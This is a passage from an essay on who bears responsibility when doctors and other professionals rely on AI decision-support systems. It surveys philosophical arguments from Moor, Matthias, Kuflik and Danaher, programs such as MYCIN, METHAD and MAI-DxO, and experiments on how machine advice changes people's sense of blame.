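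But a doctor can have good grounds for an override without understanding how the system works. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. Clinical guidelines do not settle the question. The patient is stable, and is worried about taking blood thinners after bad experiences with them. The doctor can immediately give those facts as reasons for the override, even if the system is completely opaque. An obligation to comply seems plausible only when the doctor has nothing but a hunch against the system's recommendation and no cautious option like the controller's.

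The argument also depends on the system being as good as people think. A doctor who trusted the developers' figures for Chang's Riyadh program would have felt obliged to follow it, though it was often wrong. Hardwig's definition requires a *good* reason to believe the source, and a developer's own figures are a fairly poor one.

If a doctor really was obliged to comply with the system, she did the right thing given what she could know, so she has a justification. An excuse is for someone who did something wrong but is not to blame for it. She can tell the family that the system had a good record, that she had no time to check its output, and that ignoring it would have meant risking the patient's life. This is a decent account of her decision, but van den Hoven originally argued that she could not fully give one.

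Whether the account is good enough is disputed. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends the view that clinicians need an explanation of an output over the view that a validated system is enough. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that opaque systems, though often very accurate, undermine doctors' knowledge in high-stakes situations. If they are right, the doctor can explain why she followed the system but not why this patient needed this treatment, which a family is likely to ask. She is still answerable for the decision, even though she cannot fully explain it.

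### The duty to avoid getting into that position

Van den Hoven argues that users can still bear some responsibility. He adopts the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between the duty to get a task done and the duty to do no harm in the process. He adds a meta-task responsibility, an earlier duty to make sure that one will be able to fulfil both. A doctor who has no real choice when an alarm sounds at three in the morning may still be answerable for having agreed to work with an untested system. Her enslavement is then at best a partial excuse. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for drinking before they drove, even if they could not have braked in time.

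Rooksby thinks van den Hoven's rule makes sense for someone acting alone. Her example is a man who takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat for his dog. He has to keep his Saturdays free, find out which bus to catch, and perhaps make sure that the shop will have the meat. But an employee in a large organisation relies on equipment and colleagues that she does not control, and the rule would require her to make sure that all of them were working properly. Rooksby argues that this duty belongs first to the group, which can assign it to particular members. If a hospital has appointed someone competent to test its software, nurses do not each need to arrange their own test.

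She also doubts that most employees could check the software. They are not software specialists, and even an expert is unlikely to find most of the errors that van den Hoven lists. An employee who hired an expert would have no way of assessing the expert's work. The problem is also political, because people as well as software put information into these systems. A junior employee who sees a wrong figure may be unable to tell whether it came from the software or from her manager. A duty to guarantee accurate information could require her to investigate her own superiors for deliberate falsehoods.

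Rooksby thinks organisations should instead divide the duty according to what works best and what is fair. Employees who supervise a system should get extra time for it, and everyone who uses one should get more training. She adds that few people spend their whole working day under pressure. In quieter hours they can think about how the system behaves and report anything odd, if necessary through an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office.

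These proposals are sensible, but Rooksby concedes that giving the duty to the group may leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster. Rooksby calls this "a different sort of problem", but for a bereaved family it is the main one. A duty shared by everyone until somebody assigns it is easy to neglect, so the organisation needs to name the person responsible before it starts using the system.

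### Users, designers and employers

Users can do the least on their own. A doctor who saw only a few of the Riyadh program's predictions each year could hardly have discovered how often it was wrong. But users can report strange outputs and learn the system's known limits.

Designers decide what the user sees. Pozzi and van den Hoven give them a second-order responsibility to create working conditions that protect doctors' autonomy, and say that doctors share this responsibility, individually and collectively. This partly answers Rooksby's complaint that van den Hoven puts too much responsibility on users. But a designer does not know how many doctors will be on duty when an alarm sounds.

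The employer does know, and it controls more of van den Hoven's four conditions than anyone else. A hospital chooses which system to buy and can refuse one that its staff cannot inspect. It can also test the system on its own patients, and its staffing largely determines how much time a doctor has and whether she can call a colleague. The employer should therefore carry most of the meta-task responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar shift in public administration, where responsibility for decisions in areas such as student loans, speeding tickets and tax returns has moved from front-line officials to the managers and computer experts who turn the law into software. An employer that keeps this control and still blames the user makes her what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

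### The responsibility gap

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) agrees with Friedman and Kahn that responsibility cannot pass to the machine. Even if that is true, it does not follow that the doctor remains responsible, because it may be that nobody is.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines increasingly cause harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. He focuses on control, which he thinks a manufacturer normally hands to the user along with the operating instructions. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement no longer works for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Van den Hoven excuses the user and Matthias excuses the manufacturer,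 so their arguments together could leave nobody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if the program's limitations were known in advance. But this is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the designers knew there would be false alarms and chose to accept them. They may not deserve blame, since it was probably a good choice, but they can be asked to defend it.

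Matthias wrongly dismisses the idea of having a human expert check every diagnosis, arguing that if experts were available "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Hospitals with plenty of experts also use decision-support systems, because an expert and a machine may catch different errors. Van den Hoven's argument is more troubling for these hospitals, because it suggests that an expert could be present and still be unable to check the machine.

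*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies to Matthias that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. One reason to doubt the gap is that people can be responsible for risks without being able to predict each accident. A drunk driver is responsible for the danger he creates even though he does not know whom he will hit. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning buyers of its dangers. But he argues that statistics about a machine's performance do not settle who is responsible, since they cannot guarantee against errors. He dismisses them too quickly, because a hospital that knows a system's error rate knows what risk it is imposing on its patients and can be held responsible for it.

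Some harms may still be nobody's fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a radio delay of 20 minutes. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. A hospital could likewise compensate patients without finding anyone at fault. It would still owe them an explanation, and it can decide before switching the system on who will give it.

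## The case for relying on machine advice

People who defend relying on machine advice start with its effect on patients. Even if a hospital did everything the critics ask, its doctors might still do worse than the machine, and patients would get worse care. They think that a professional who ignores better advice is failing in her responsibility, and that researchers can find out whether the advice is better.

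### Competence as something to test

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the American philosopher James Moor argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question. He criticised confident answers on both sides. He thought that the artificial-intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had no good evidence for their 1958 prediction that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems, and that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had not established his view that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

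Moor also argued that computers can make decisions, not just help people make them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, compared the resulting positions and picked a move, which is what people do when they decide. Humans may hold the authority while a computer makes the decisions, just as voters use a president to make decisions and the president still makes them. Moor insisted on this because, like the critics, he thought that people who call the computer a mere tool can easily miss how much control they are handing over.

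He proposed judging competence by two kinds of evidence, the record of past decisions and the justifications for them. How much each matters depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. Under clear standards, every decision is plainly correct or incorrect. If a bettor keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, such as those for choosing a career, people can't sort many decisions this way, so the justifications matter more. For example, a colleague can assess a professor's grading by reading the reasons for each grade, but not by counting the incorrect ones.

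Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before anyone had positively identified the bacteria. It had over 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. A doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice, and the answer came from the same rules that had produced the advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor noted that this record could not be completely clear, because experts sometimes disagree about the right treatment.

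Evidence about the program's internal workings can help, but Moor thought it unnecessary if the program performs well enough. People routinely judge one another competent without looking inside each other's heads. If he is right, van den Hoven's user, who cannot inspect the system, may still have the evidence she needs, provided someone has kept an honest record of its results.

### Weizenbaum's objection

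The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought competence was the wrong thing to ask about. In a passage Moor quotes, he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He regarded a computer as an outsider to human affairs, as a person can be an outsider to another culture, so he thought its grounds for a decision would never suit the situation.

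Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from elsewhere may treat the members of an isolated tribe better than anyone in the tribe could, and a computer that never catches an infection may still give good advice about infections. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, he had not shown that they must be unacceptable. If he meant the reasons a computer could offer, those might conceivably include detailed legal precedents or even a superb theory of justice. Moor argued only that this was possible.

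This is a good reply to the words "always and necessarily", which were far too strong, but a weaker version of the objection survives. A defendant may reasonably want the person who sentences him to understand what prison would mean to him, even if a machine would choose the same sentence. That supports keeping a human judge, but it doesn't give the judge a reason to ignore a well-tested prediction.

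### Three maxims and one limit

Moor then asked whether people should bar computers from making some decisions, even ones computers could make competently. He considered three rules and called each a "dubious maxim".

Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make medical decisions if its diagnoses and treatment suggestions saved many more lives than doctors' own, even if doctors would rather decide themselves. This argument challenges the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make, such as which shoe to put on first.

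Moor objected to the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. He argued that some work, such as prolonged space travel, may be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept slightly worse decisions than to make people do it.

Moor also rejected the rule he called the "most reasonable of all", that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override. If computers drove cars much more safely than people do, and the accident rate rose sharply whenever people overrode them, he thought there would be a persuasive case for making overrides impossible.

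Most defenders of decision-support systems stop short of removing people's ability to override them, because a system that nobody can override no longer supports anyone's decision. Moor's car example also favours his argument by stipulating that overrides do harm, whereas in a real profession someone has to measure how often they help. Everyone in a car also wants to arrive without a crash, but a doctor who refuses to withdraw treatment may fully accept the system's prediction and still disagree about what is worth doing.

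Moor accepted one permanent limit, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by those values and have no further standard for judging the values themselves. He thought this would leave computers a wide range of work, since people rarely decide to change their basic values.

Moor seems to have underestimated how often decisions involve priorities among basic values. The threshold for withdrawing life support expresses such a priority, and the clinicians in Steinberg and colleagues' survey did not agree on what the threshold should be. By Moor's own rule, a computer may estimate that a patient has a 92% chance of dying, but people have to set the threshold.

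Moor, like Friedman and Kahn, held that people who rely on a computer cannot hand their responsibility over to it. They therefore have a continuing duty to ask what the computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it would serve our values better than a human would. He gave the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. He warned that strong pressures, including economic incentives, could easily undermine the duty to ask. His case for reliance therefore holds only where people keep asking these questions, and the critics' slippery slope describes a hospital where people have stopped doing so.

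### What a person keeps after deferring

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished six senses of "responsible" and asked in which of them a computer could be responsible for a decision. He concluded that autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready, at least from time to time, to check that the expert is working as they authorised it to, and to withdraw the authority if it isn't.

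Kuflik's duty to review a system is more practical than asking a doctor to justify every piece of advice at the bedside. She can follow an alarm at night and help review the last hundred alarms on a quiet afternoon. The duty also adds to van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility, which mainly concerns what users should do before relying on a system, because it continues for as long as they use the system.

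But somebody has to be able to do the review. Kuflik warned that if people rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the experience and insight behind them, the programs will magnify human fallibility. A hospital that followed its system for twenty years might have nobody left who could tell that the system had gone wrong.

He also thought that some tasks are inappropriate to hand over even to something more reliable, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. Using a program to fill in the crossword defeats the purpose, which is to solve it oneself. Medicine is mostly different, because its purpose is the patient's health and not the doctor's satisfaction. The closest medical case may be the conversation with a family about stopping treatment. A family may want the doctor to have thought about their father, and more accurate advice from a screen would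 not give them that.

### The surgeon at three in the morning

Human decisions can be less careful than the ones critics often compare with machine advice. A kidney-transplant surgeon told Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg that someone had woken him at 3 a.m. to say that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because it was becoming less likely to work. He was groggy, could not review their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

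In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) argue that hospital ethics committees have problems too. Their members rarely have time to read everything, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and can fall into groupthink. Moral judgements go wrong through ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias. Almost everyone accepts that these are faults, at least in other people, so using a machine to correct them would apply standards people already hold.

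The researchers propose building a model of the surgeon's own moral judgement. They ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They tidy the list and test it on new respondents. Then they show people pairs of patients for whom the relevant facts conflict, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who doesn't, and ask who should get the kidney. Respondents can also choose a coin flip, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. The researchers use machine learning to find the weights that best predict each person's choices. Finally, they try to correct for ignorance and bias, for example by measuring how choices change when people have more information.

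In early results, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and whether a patient looks after children or elderly relatives.

In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example, a surgeon would make his own choice at 3 a.m. and then consult the model. If it agreed, he could be more confident. If it disagreed, he would have a reason to think again, or to ask someone else if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that the doctor still has to decide. They dismiss the worry that such help would erode people's moral skills as "overblown", but offer no evidence about it.

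This is probably the most attractive version of the case for reliance, because the surgeon has made the moral judgements himself, in hundreds of practice cases and when he was awake, so it is hard to say he is avoiding them. But a model trained on his choices will also reproduce any consistent prejudice that he doesn't know about. Leaving race out of the data helps only partly, since facts such as postcodes can stand in for it. The researchers would compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients got a kidney and correct for any difference, but this works only for biases that somebody thinks to look for.

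### A program that gives ethical advice

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a program that advises on whether to go ahead with a treatment. It uses three of the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The researchers left out the fourth, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly.

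A user answers twenty questions, such as how much the treatment is likely to lengthen the patient's life, how it would affect quality of life, and whether the patient is able to make the decision. The answers go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as "autonomy". At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the weights of the connections:

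new value = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Here the a's are the values of the other nodes, the w's are the weights, and f is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. An output near 1 is a strong recommendation for the treatment, and one near 0 is a strong recommendation against it.

A genetic algorithm set the weights. It started from random guesses, kept those that came closest to the answers treated as correct, and combined and altered them over many generations. Those answers came from 69 cases in medical-ethics textbooks. Where a textbook didn't give a preferred solution, the researchers' own ethics team judged what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

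The researchers trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this with three different splits. Its answers matched those of the textbooks and ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. In one case, the parents of a ten-year-old with leukaemia wanted to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects, although the child's prognosis was very promising. METHAD's answer, like the ethicists', was to continue.

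At first, the program made errors with fully competent patients who refused a treatment that would help them greatly, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Its output for these patients was 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treatment. The formula may explain why. In a much simplified network with invented weights, suppose that the expected benefits add 2 to the total and the refusal subtracts 1.5. With a common choice of f, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the output is about 0.62, which means treating the patient against her will. If the refusal subtracts 4, the output falls to about 0.12. Most ethicists think that a competent refusal settles the matter however large the benefit, but a program that adds up weighted factors has to learn a large enough weight for refusal to have that effect. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by giving the program more examples in which autonomy decides the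 case.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had argued shortly before against basing such programs on principles, saying that concepts such as autonomy and justice are too vague to program and that principles conflict with no rule for resolving the conflict. Learning the weights from cases, as METHAD does, partly addresses these objections, although its designers did have to drop justice. The philosopher Rosemarie Tong, whom Meier and colleagues quote, objects that morality is more than applying principles correctly. Meier and colleagues accept that other approaches suit some problems better, and that their program will always be harder to follow than a good discussion among ethicists. They suggest using it to train students or to give informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee, and they do not intend it to run unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

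### Relief from tragic choices

METHAD's designers want to help people make moral judgements. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, thinks it could also be good to help people avoid some of them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he opposes the usual view that a responsibility gap is always a problem to solve. Gogoshin (2024) lists harms that other writers expect from such gaps, including damage to healthcare providers' ability to meet their moral duties. The list includes Danaher's own 2016 argument that the gaps could undermine public trust in the rule of law.

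Danaher's newer argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, has a duty to each. Danaher adopts the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that such a conflict leaves a "remainder". A man who believes he married on a Friday, then finds that the date was a Saturday, has nothing left of his first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like the holiday choice, so the doctor will go on feeling that she failed the patient she didn't save.

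Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can pretend that the choice wasn't tragic, which is dishonest and may not last. They can take responsibility for it, which develops their character but often brings guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate it, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a field. Delegating to other people moves the burden onto them, as with the content moderators Danaher mentions, who look at traumatic material so that other Facebook users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it does less harm. But people benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has to answer for the choice.

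Danaher adds that the choice must really be tragic, that the system must be reliable and take account of the competing values, and that people must keep making enough moral decisions to stay good at making them. He suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate the victims if the delegation leads to serious unexpected harm. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend one another's work, praises the article for making the reviewer question basic assumptions, and notes that Danaher has more to say about moral responsibility than about legal liability.

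The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises the best objection. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide money between treatments for different illnesses and something goes wrong, they seem just as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves, because they chose to delegate the decision.

Danaher replies that the managers may be blameless for delegating even if the division was bad, just as the farmers may be right to use an arbitrator who then decides badly. That is fair, but the managers still have to answer for the choice to delegate. Danaher also says that people should not be responsible for the outcomes of tragic choices, since no decision would have been clearly right. If so, the machine isn't needed, because colleagues and courts could stop blaming doctors for choices that had no good option, and the doctors could still explain what they did.

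When two patients' claims are equal, tossing a coin would spare the doctor the burden of choosing just as well as a machine would. Danaher answers that other cases, such as hospital budgets, involve many unequal considerations that a person or a machine ought to weigh. But if they can be weighed well or badly, the people affected can reasonably ask how it was done. Danaher even suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable, because a visible trade-off brings the burden back. He is defending almost exactly what this report calls a moral crutch. His argument is strongest for relieving professionals of guilt and blame, and much weaker for excusing them from giving reasons, because a family that receives no reasons carries a burden too.

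### What success at diagnosis supports

Moor's imagined medical computer is no longer very far-fetched. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for a system called MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. The study, published in *Science*, used simulated cases in which both the system and the doctors started from the patient's first complaint and had to ask for everything else. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the figures:

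| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency-department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could use reference materials. In an earlier test in 2025, doctors could not use textbooks, search engines or colleagues, and they got 19.9% right against the system's 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The gap remained very large when doctors could look things up. The comparison leaves out the specialists and teams who normally handle such hard cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out, but many patients first see a generalist working alone. The coordination isn't the main reason for the lead, since the language model GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the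 hard cases right by itself.

Consider a generalist who disagrees with the system about one of the hard cases, and suppose that one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, the odds favour the system by

(0.832 × 0.639) : (0.361 × 0.168) ≈ 8.8 : 1.

For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives about 4.6 to 1. If doctors tend to get the same cases wrong as the system does, the odds in its favour are higher still. Unless a doctor has information about the patient that the system lacks, she would find it hard to justify to the patient why she preferred her own diagnosis. Calling her reliance on the system a crutch seems wrong here, because she is using the best available evidence on a question of fact.

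Moor's warning about money also applies here. The tests MAI-DxO chose cost an estimated third to half as much as those the doctors chose. A hospital that could save that much would have a strong incentive to adopt the system quickly, without examining closely where it fails. Microsoft plans the kind of testing Moor asked for. In a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

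None of this shows that the doctor should also defer on whether to stop treatment. A diagnosis falls under Moor's clear standards because each test case has an established answer that doesn't depend on the doctors taking part. METHAD's 75%, by contrast, measures agreement with textbooks and a team of ethicists, and Meier and colleagues say that even ethics committees' decisions are not morally objective. A program that scored 100% would only have learned to decide as those people do, including any mistakes they all share.

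Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that many people who accept AI for diagnosing diseases are horrified by the idea of AI choosing who gets a kidney, though lives depend on both. This may be because a diagnosis has an objectively correct answer and an allocation doesn't, or because a machine cannot know what it is like to be a patient fighting to stay alive. The two authors hope to meet these objections by building people's moral concerns into the system.

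Moor would say that where standards are fuzzy, we should look at the machine's justifications. That is good advice, but it doesn't support deference the way a good record does. A doctor who is poor at diagnosis can still see that the system is right 83% of the time. To see that a moral justification is good, she has to think through the moral question herself, and by then she has made the judgement she might have left to the machine. The justification also has to be the real basis of the advice. MYCIN's was, because the same rules produced its advice and its justifications, but another system could give a persuasive argument unrelated to how it reached its recommendation.

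Moral advice can be partly tested, though. Almost everyone agrees that a patient's race should not affect who gets a kidney, and that a competent adult may refuse a transfusion, so researchers can count how often a system gets such cases wrong. On unseen cases of patients refusing treatment, METHAD agreed with the ethicists 92% of the time. It agreed only 60% of the time where someone wanted treatment that was probably futile, perhaps partly because ethicists themselves find those cases less clear. Both samples were small (11 refusals and nine requests). A doctor could reasonably treat a system's disagreement as a warning in settled cases, but only as another opinion in unsettled ones.

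Better diagnosis can still change moral decisions by changing what doctors know. Suppose a system like MAI-DxO finds that the patient with a 92% chance of dying has a treatable infection that his doctors missed. They may then no longer need to consider stopping treatment, and a doctor who refused to consult the system would have let him die needlessly. If the system finds no such infection, the doctor knows more about his chances, but she and his family still have to decide whether those chances are good enough to continue treatment.

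## Do people feel less responsible when a machine advises them?

A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis may still feel that the decision about treatment is hers. Critics expect that feeling to fade, and some writers think this is already established. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, says that people feel less responsible for AI-generated decisions even when they technically made the final choice, and that such systems can work as moral buffers. The experimental evidence is less clear, mostly because the experiments don't all compare machine advice with the same thing.

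The most direct test is to compare professionals who get machine advice with others who don't. The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* comes close to this. Military cadets and officers controlled a simulated drone and chose whether to bomb a target. They made some decisions with AI advice and others without, under either high or low time pressure. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong.

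The participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when they had little time. AI support also made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, though time pressure did not make this worse. When the AI made a mistake, they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility.

This is the best evidence for the critics' psychological claim, because it includes people with relevant training and decisions made without AI. The readjustment is mildly reassuring, but obvious mistakes are the easiest to react to, and a wrong prognosis in intensive care usually looks no different from a correct one.

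### Real and nominal choices

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when a system takes options away. They recruited 274 people online to oversee ten delivery drone flights, each shown in a short video. Each time the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. On the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

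People with one option felt less responsible than people in any other group. Those with two options did not differ significantly from those with four or six. Restricting people to one option left them no choice, but it also made their decisions faster and more accurate, and the flights safer. Cutting the options from six to four or two made no detectable difference to accuracy.

The one-option group could technically refuse, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because refusing did nothing to help a drone in trouble. Their choice was nominal, because they could refuse but had no reason to. A real choice needs at least two options that a sensible person might take, and enough information and freedom to pick between them.

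People in the one-option group had little control over the crash and were right to feel less responsible for it, so their answers are little cause for concern. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it, which fits the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A decision-support system would be a moral crutch if it made people feel less responsible while they still had a real choice, and the groups with two or four options showed no sign of that.

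Whether a choice is real depends on what the options lead to, not just on how many there are. Suppose a system recommends withdrawing treatment and the doctor can only accept or dismiss the recommendation. She has a real choice, because dismissing it keeps the patient on treatment, which may well be the right decision. A drone overseer who dismissed the only action offered, however, just left the drone in danger.

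The last flight points to the opposite problem. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people who had several options felt more responsible for it than people who had one. A designer could exploit this by leaving a useless second option on the screen, so that the user still feels responsible for something she cannot control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. A pseudo-choice would help turn the user into the moral crumple zone described earlier.

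The result has another possible explanation. People with more options made more mistakes on the first nine flights, so they may have been thinking of crashes that really were their fault. The experiment also had no group working without an AI system. The group with six options came close, but its members may have assumed that the AI had checked all six and found them safe.

### Sharing the blame with a machine or a colleague

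In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite of what critics expect. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and had made a harmful mistake. One member was a human employee, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. The story didn't reveal which of them was at fault. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

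| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Points to that person, with a human colleague | Points to that person, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Loans too large to repay | Themselves | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | Themselves | 45.3 | 55.6 |
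| Discriminatory lending (repeat) | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI rather than a colleague. It was higher even when participants judged themselves, although people usually like to shift blame elsewhere. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the study that tested this idea, differences in perceived freedom accounted for 5.3 points of an average 12.2-point effect. Beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the result.

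But a slider that divides 100 points measures a person's share of responsibility, which can rise even as the person feels less responsible. Suppose a loan officer working alone would rate her responsibility for a mistake at 9 out of 10. With a colleague, she rates herself and the colleague at 5 each. With an AI, she rates herself at 6 and the AI at 4. Her share is 50% with the colleague and 60% with the AI, much as in these studies. Yet she feels less responsible with the AI than she would alone, as the drone operators in *Split-Second Decisions* did. The numbers are invented, but they show that both findings can be true.

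Participants who judged themselves also gave the AI between 41 and 52 of the 100 points, a large share for something that Friedman and Kahn think cannot be responsible for anything. Computer-science students had done the same in interviews that Friedman and Millett published in 1997 and Cummings cited. Longin (2023) describes more recent studies in which people divided responsibility between medical AI systems and the clinicians supervising them. A slider may exaggerate this tendency because it doesn't let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the software company.

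### Whether other people accept the excuse

A user may feel fully responsible and still hope that others will blame the machine. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested whether others do so, using real money, in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* People first chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some had read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the two options. Then 633 Americans judged these choices. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment. Each point spent took three from the person being punished.

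Without any advice, a selfish choice drew an average punishment of 5.41 points. After selfish advice, the average was 4.35 if a human had written the advice and 4.33 if an AI had, so AI advice was no better an excuse than human advice. Both were small excuses, reducing the average fine from about 65p to 52p.

Judges also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, they gave a human adviser 37.8 points out of 100 and an AI adviser 35.7. The AI also got less than the human in the lending studies, but the gap here is much smaller, perhaps because an adviser, human or AI, plays a smaller part than a teammate who shares the work. People judging someone else gave the AI about 35 points in both sets of studies, but they gave a human colleague on a lending team 45 to 49.

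Judges also punished people more for going against advice. People who acted selfishly after reading advice to be generous received 6.12 points of punishment, more than those who had read no advice. Surprisingly, people who gave to the charity after a human had advised them to be selfish also received slightly more punishment than generous people without advice (2.24 points against 1.92). If hospital managers react the same way, they may think slightly less of a doctor who overrides a system, even when she was right. But a game about charity is weak evidence about hospitals, and these judges could punish only the person who chose, not the adviser.

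Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received advice felt the same shared responsibility whether it came from a human or an AI. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms. This preference suggests that the managers doubted they could shift much of the blame to a machine.

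People sometimes use machines to avoid responsibility when they can hand over the whole task. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money gave significantly less to the other person if they had involved an AI, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Scientific American describes experiments, published in *Nature*, in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI, especially when they could do so without explicitly asking it to cheat. Nils Köbis, who worked on that research, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that interfaces should make it harder to "hide behind the machine". The people in these studies chose to use a machine and stood to gain from it, unlike a social worker whose employer puts a risk score on every file. The results therefore apply more to employers who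 buy a system to avoid blame than to the staff who have to use it.

### Feeling responsible for a borrowed judgement

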